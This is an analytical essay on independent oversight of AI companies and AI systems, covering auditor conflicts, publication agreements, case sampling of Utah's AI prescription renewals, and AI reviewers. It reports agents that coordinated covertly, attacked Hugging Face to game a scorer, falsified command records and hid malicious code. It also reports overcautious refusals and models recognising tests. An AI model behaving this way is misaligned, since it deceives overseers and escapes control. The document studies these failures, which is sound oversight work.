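Paying evaluators from a pool would remove the direct payment from companies, but companies could still invite only the evaluators they liked. In the Gujarat experiment, a central fund paid the pollution auditors, and the researchers also chose which plants they visited. An AI regulator could likewise assign approved evaluators to companies. It couldn't yet choose them at random from a long list, because few organisations are competent to do this work.

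The best argument for letting companies choose is that competition could produce better methods than a single regulator would. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield made this case in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Hadfield was later one of the four experts who advised California, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

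Critics object that such a market would reward leniency, because the auditor's customer is the company it audits. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government can withdraw a private regulator's licence if it fails to achieve the required outcomes. This works only if the government can measure those outcomes. It can count car crashes, but it may not be able to tell a strict AI auditor from a lenient one until a disaster happens. A market in audit methods therefore seems reasonable only if someone rechecks the auditors' work or gives them models with known faults to find.

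Conflicts can also come from people changing jobs. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at an AI company has a reason to soften criticism of it. One contributor to Ziosi's report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but it shows how small the pool of experts is.

### Rivals testing each other's models

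AI companies have also tried reviewing each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI said the aim was to keep testing each company's models in new and challenging situations. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic argued no single team could think of every useful test, because designing these scenarios involves so many choices.

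OpenAI and Anthropic each found faults, including some in their own models. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time because they were unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better overall than Claude Opus 4, but some other OpenAI models were more likely to help with misuse.

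A company trying only to damage a rival wouldn't have reported that the rival's model did better than its own. It is harder to rule out that the companies were lenient with each other, because each knew the other was about to publish a report on it. The accounting profession's rules forbid this kind of swap. The companies also chose which tests to run and looked only at models the public could already use, so they learned little about each other's training or internal practices.

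The exercise had little effect on decisions about releases. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, a newer model than any in the test. Cross-testing seems a good way to share ideas for tests, since each company may look for faults the other hasn't considered. But it is a poor substitute for an outsider with access to the company, and competitors won't willingly give each other that access.

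### What reviewers may publish

Publication terms have improved quite quickly, though not everywhere. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but the disclosure doesn't show whether OpenAI removed anything.

METR had obtained better terms earlier in the year for a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no right to approve its publication. A report on the whole industry may be easier for a company to accept, because readers are less likely to treat it as a verdict on that company alone.

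Anthropic now has three levels of outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR, at the top level, can also publish its own assessments of incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

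Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can conclude.

The agreement has a separate rule for what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. According to the terms quoted in thezvi, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

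Some rule like this is sensible, since the engineer might be mistaken. But it is most restrictive when an employee knows something that nobody wrote down. An independent person who could talk to the engineer in confidence and check her account would be better placed than OpenAI to decide.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may be the models outsiders most need to know about, because the public can't test them.

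Outside reviewers have published unfavourable findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) released its review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR originally judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In October, one researcher from METR and another from the non-profit Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after spending three weeks trying to defeat it, according to METR's list of publications. Outside review at these companies is therefore more than public relations, although outsiders can't know what reviewers with stricter agreements left out.

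### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter setting out the least that embedded evaluation should involve. People from METR and Transluce were among the signatories, so evaluators helped write the terms they would like to receive. The conditions are still a useful comparison because they came out before either company had announced its arrangements.

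| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies, other major business with them or payment that depends on findings | Mostly met | Doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Not at the highest level of access | Met |
| Publication of findings and evidence, with limited and temporary redactions | Mostly met | Partly met for Apollo, not for Transluce's results on internal models |
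| Protection against retaliation, including secure funding | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access like that of senior staff, including private conversations | Mostly met | Not met |

Protection against retaliation may be the hardest condition to meet by agreement. A developer can promise not to sue an evaluator but still decline to renew the contract. A law that required the developer to have an evaluator, and let someone else choose the next one, would protect the evaluator better than a promise would.

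The letter also asks for prompt, unfiltered contact between evaluators and a company's board, which would help if managers were withholding a bad finding. Duntsch's hospital and Redding's managers had reasons to keep quiet about their surgeons, and an AI company's executives may have similar reasons when a profitable release is near.

### How sure a review can make anyone

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how thorough a review was. A reviewer might call a company safe after reading its public reports or after spending a year inside it. At the lower levels, reviewers rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it decides whether to release a model.

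Level 1 is roughly the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where reviewers see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet practical. At level 4, a reviewer could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A reviewer trying to reach level 4 would have to know, for example, that the model she was examining was the one employees used, and that nobody had deleted unfavorable records. Reading more documents prepared by the company wouldn't settle this. She would need to check the company's computers directly, and researchers are still developing ways to do that.

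An accurate finding can quickly become outdated. Hospital accreditation can last three years, but a developer might change a model's training or tools a week after a review. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they no longer do. If a reviewer cleared an agent without internet access, the clearance should end the day the company gives it access.

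### What happens after a bad finding

Companies can still train and release a model after an unfavourable review. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, about three months later, and the review had no automatic effect on the model it covered. Bad publicity may put pressure on a company, particularly one that sells to businesses that worry about safety, but only if customers understand the finding and the company thinks they might leave.

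The law can punish some failures afterwards. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training an advanced model. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. If California adopted its experts' recommendations, the state could shut down a dangerous model without waiting for a lawsuit to end.

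A shutdown is a severe penalty, though, and regulators may be as reluctant to use it as accreditors are to fail a hospital. Brundage and colleagues suggest milder ways to attach consequences to a review. Governments could refuse to buy AI for hospitals or the military unless an auditor had examined the developer. Insurers could charge companies less if they had good audits, as the nuclear industry's insurer does for plants that INPO rates highly.

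They also want to hold the auditors accountable. Organisations in AI evaluation would set up a programme that accredits auditors in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in cyberattacks couldn't use the same credential to assess biological weapons risks. Policymakers would separately create the "auditor of auditors", which could revoke the accreditation of auditors who missed obvious problems. Auditors and researchers who acted in good faith and followed accepted practice would get some legal protection, so that a developer couldn't intimidate them with a lawsuit.

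Insurance may be the quickest of these to arrange, because it doesn't need a new public body. But some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer those requests soon, and to require any advanced AI developer that sells to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

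## Reviewing the work of AI systems case by case

The outside evaluators at AI companies mostly study models and the people who train them. Reviewers can also examine what an AI system did in particular cases, much as a peer review committee reads a surgeon's records. In some ways this should be easier than reviewing a surgeon, because software can log everything it does. But AI systems can produce more work than people have time to read, so companies increasingly use other AI systems to read it.

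### From the log to an error rate

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI system to renew prescriptions. A patient asks for more blood pressure tablets, the system asks her about side effects and other medicines, and it either renews the prescription or passes her to a doctor. The clinics want to know how often it makes a serious mistake, such as renewing a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys. They could find out like this:

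1. The clinics write down what counts as a serious error and which version of the system they are reviewing.
2. Someone who doesn't work for the developer picks cases at random from the full log. She can add extra cases from risky groups, such as patients on blood thinners, if she analyses them separately.
3. She mixes in an equal number of renewals that doctors handled and puts everything in the same format, so that readers can't tell which are which. AI systems often have a recognisable style, so she also asks the readers to guess. If they are right much more than half the time, the disguise has failed.
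4. At least two doctors or pharmacists score each case separately against the standard of care, without knowing what happened to the patient. A third reads the cases on which they disagree.
5. She works out the error rate for the system and for the doctors, with a range of plausible values for each.
6. The clinics act on a limit that they set in advance. They might stop the system from renewing one drug, or have a doctor approve every case until the developer fixes the fault.

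The doctors' cases help disguise which cases are the system's, and they also give the clinics a baseline. If readers find serious errors in 2% of the system's renewals, the clinics can't tell whether that is bad until they know how often the same readers find serious errors in the doctors' work.

Often the readers will find no serious errors at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution to:

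(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. So after n clean cases, the clinics can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

| Random cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors at that rate in 20,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
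| 2,000 | 0.15% | 30 |

These limits assume that readers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 64%, the average for the doctors in the Ontario study, finding no serious errors in 250 cases would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.9%. A single serious error in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Utah's AI prescriber

Utah has been testing a system like this since January 2026. It lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but not to write new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. According to Fortune (2026), doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the AI can work alone, and 10% of cases after that. Healthesystems describes a different schedule, in which doctors review the first 250 patients in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards.

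Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctors also thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it refused to renew.

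The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had doubts about, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If each doctor independently recognises 64% of bad renewals, both will object to only 41% of them, and the rest will count as appropriate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and knew they were checking its AI. The state has since started an independent review.

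In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But doctors don't agree with each other very well, and rare but dangerous errors barely change an agreement rate. If a system dangerously renewed one prescription in 200, those errors would lower its agreement rate by at most half a percentage point. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

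It is more useful to know how dangerous the disagreements were. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements posed at most "minor-to-moderate" risks. Doctronic supplied the analysis, so it also needs independent checking.

Doctronic's claims before the pilot were much stronger. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, and one of its founders called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Urgent care is different work, so the 99.2% and the 91% aren't directly comparable. But even a perfect record in 500 cases couldn't support the founder's claim.

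The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the two sides have since set up a joint working group, and that by October four companies were running pilots in the state.

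### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Routine sampling is a poor way to investigate a disaster because reviewers need to reconstruct what happened as well as count mistakes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents had done and whether they had tried to hide it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

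OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. By its authors' estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

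OpenAI's choice of records nearly limited the investigation. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample couldn't show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript each had come from. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Hospital reviewers could do something similar by picking names from the operating theatre's schedule and checking that the hospital had included those patients' files.

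In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. If a surgeon falsifies her notes, reviewers can catch her by comparing them with the nurses' notes. Companies similarly need a second record of what an agent did, kept where the agent can't change it.

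The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its decisions about editing and redactions. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is calling for outside experts to have broader access, including to training data, and says it has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour.

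### Two papers and their expert judges

Reviewers of advanced work may need to know the subject extremely well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. Each question went to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

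They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and gave up on their most ambitious plans within ten hours. They also finished with time left and more than half their credits unspent.

The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were better qualified than most conference reviewers. But they knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Hiding the AI's authorship would have been difficult, since nobody else had written a paper on the unpublished question. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could judge for themselves. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways.

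Two cases can't establish a failure rate. Even a system whose papers deserved acceptance three-quarters of the time would have about a 6% chance of two rejections in a row. The detailed criticisms are more useful than the number of rejections, because they show what the agents did badly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Expert review on this scale is impossible for everyday work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and almost 200,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company adopts them.

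| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of those pull requests grew roughly ninefold. By the same rough arithmetic, human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, far less than the overall increase.

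This doesn't seem to have caused obvious faults at the company. The share of changes that developers had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

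A company in this position should probably have people carefully read a random sample of changes, along with every change to dangerous parts of the code, such as payments or passwords, rather than glance at everything. Reviewers who approve most changes without comment may not be adding much. The company could also use the random sample to estimate how many faults the AI reviewers were missing.

### How good AI reviewers are

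AI reviewers find real faults. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents repeatedly asked AI tools to review their drafts. The tools never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research.

At the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, papers got an AI review alongside the human ones. Of the authors and committee members who answered a survey, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

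Surveys measure whether people like a review, not whether it is right. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a better test, in which 45 scientists judged individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. When an AI made a point that no human reviewer had made, the point was correct 81.8% of the time. AI reviewers can therefore add something, but an editor who accepted all these extra points would be wrong on nearly one in five.

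The same study also compared how often reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper:

| Pair of reviewers | Same criticism |
|---|---|
| Two people | 3.4% |
| A person and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

An editor who replaces one of three human reviewers with an AI will therefore get nearly as wide a range of criticisms as before. Replacing all three would narrow the range a lot. A panel of three AIs commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's criticisms.

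The Hugging Face investigators also had to rely on AI reviewers, because a single transcript could be longer than anyone could read in the time available. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice its errors. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it described nonexistent differences between two datasets.

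The AI analyst also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst, it said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the plan. The investigators saw no clear sign of lying, but weren't confident they would have detected it.

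### Why another company's model may not be independent

Having a different company's model do the review helps less if the two models tend to miss the same errors. If each model misses 10% of serious errors, and they miss them independently, only 1% will get past both. But if the second model misses half of the errors that get past the first, 5% will get past both.

Kim and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models picked the same wrong answer. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. On one set of results, the tested models matched 60% of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, matched more often. So did the more accurate models, even when they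 came from different companies.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two good models could choose the same one without a hidden connection. But a hospital that relies on the second model has the same problem whatever the cause. Developers also train their models on much of the same public text and often use similar methods, which probably leads the models to make some of the same mistakes.

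Models can also be biased judges of one another. Earlier research had found that models favour their own answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had AI models grade answers from dozens of others, and found that the graders also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after they adjusted for the models' accuracy, so it wasn't only that accurate models gave high scores to other accurate models.

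A model from a rival company may repeat the first model's mistakes, just as Kenneth Moses, an outside expert, repeated the FBI's mistake in the Mayfield fingerprint case. Before relying on a second model, a company could plant a few hundred known faults in realistic cases, give the cases to both models, and see whether they miss the same faults. If they do, the company should look for a different kind of check, such as a human expert or an ordinary program that flags dangerous drug combinations.

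### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes test results harder to trust. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models whether a record came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its score is probably a poor guide to how well current models recognize tests.

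Recognising a test is a problem only if a model behaves differently because of it, as hospital staff seem to do slightly during inspection weeks. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were doing a test and went much further, trying to work out how the scorer would read their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

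Case review has an advantage over testing because reviewers can pick records from ordinary work after the system has finished it. When a patient asks for blood pressure tablets, for example, there is no test for the system to recognise. The system could still behave well only because it expects someone to read the log later, but then it would have to behave well all the time.

Companies will still need tests for dangers that are too rare or too serious to wait for. They could slip invented cases into real work, as in Houston's blind proficiency tests. Houston's analysts sometimes spotted the fakes, and a model might detect a made-up patient whose medical history is too tidy. A real record with one detail changed would be harder to spot.

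### What changes when the professional is software

Reviewers can often give an AI system the same case again, whereas they can't ask a surgeon to repeat an operation. They can also change one fact, such as the patient's kidney function, to see whether the system's answer changes when it should. They may need to run the same case many times, because the system can give different answers to the same question. If it does something dangerous in 2% of runs, reviewers who run the case ten times will miss the problem 82% of the time.

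Reviewers also need access to the original model. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outsiders from testing explanations. A company could instead keep such a model in a secure, isolated system where investigators can rerun it.

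A doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients, but if an AI system overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs, it will do so in every clinic that uses it. An error rate of 0.1% may therefore hide a fault that affects the same small group of patients nearly every time, so reviewers should look for patterns among the errors as well as count them. One advantage of software is that a developer can correct every copy at once.

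Each correction also makes earlier reviews less reliable. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune their system to approve more medications, because doctors had found it overly cautious. The extra renewals would be the ones the old version rated too doubtful to approve, so the 91% agreement rate wouldn't apply to them. At a minimum, a developer should rerun old cases after every update and have people review a new random sample.

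An AI model has no career to lose, so a sanction has to affect the company that built it or the clinic that uses it. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the arrangement at any time, and patients can still sue. The state's threat to end the arrangement is credible because Doctronic would lose its legal protection and, with it, the business it built on the pilot.

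### Licensing medical AI

Some researchers want to go further and license medical AI much as states license doctors. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed this in the journal *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a comparison that works roughly like this:

| | Doctor | AI system under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
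| Before the licence | A degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of each skill, then a supervised trial at an approved hospital |
| What the licence allows | Particular medical services | Particular tasks and patients, with a set degree of independence |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee does the same |
| Later checks | Continuing education and assessments | Tests every year and reports on results |
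| Discipline | A board can fine her or take away her licence | A board can demand a fix or take away the system's licence |

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. An AI system would have to score at or above the median for recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. People would then supervise it and review its cases before it got a one- or two-year licence. Bergman told Penn LDI that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, so AI systems will have to handle some care with little or no supervision. A patient in a rural clinic who now waits weeks could see a licensed AI system online, and it would pass anything serious to a person.

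The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it suggests a kind of "board exam" followed by testing with real cases, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The FDA might compare a device with a typical doctor or with the consensus of an expert panel. It hasn't committed to any of this, and Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper isn't even draft guidance and contains 26 questions.

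Exams seem to be the weakest part of these plans. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the medical licensing exam in 2023, when hardly anyone would have trusted it to treat patients. A person who passes can usually do simpler things the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is confused, but regulators can't assume this of an AI system. The supervised trial is much better evidence, as long as the developer doesn't choose the cases or employ all the reviewers.

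A median standard also means something different for software. Half of all doctors are below the median, but they make different mistakes, and other doctors often catch them. If one AI system replaced thousands of doctors, it would repeat the same mistakes across all their patients, so it would be reasonable to demand a lower rate of serious errors from it than from a typical doctor.

Bressman and colleagues would also leave much of the discipline to state medical boards, which have often taken no action when hospitals reported a doctor. Their public database of disciplined AI systems would, however, improve on the National Practitioner Data Bank, which withholds doctors' names from the public.

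An editorial published with the proposal, summarised in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether regulators would have enough expertise and who would be responsible for the system. One company may train the underlying model, a second adapt it for medicine, and a hospital connect it to its records. If the system renews the wrong drug, each can blame the others. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising doctor and hospital liable for riskier tasks, and the developer liable when the system works more independently on safer ones. The two companies could still argue over which of them is the developer, so a regulator should make them name one responsible company before issuing the licence.
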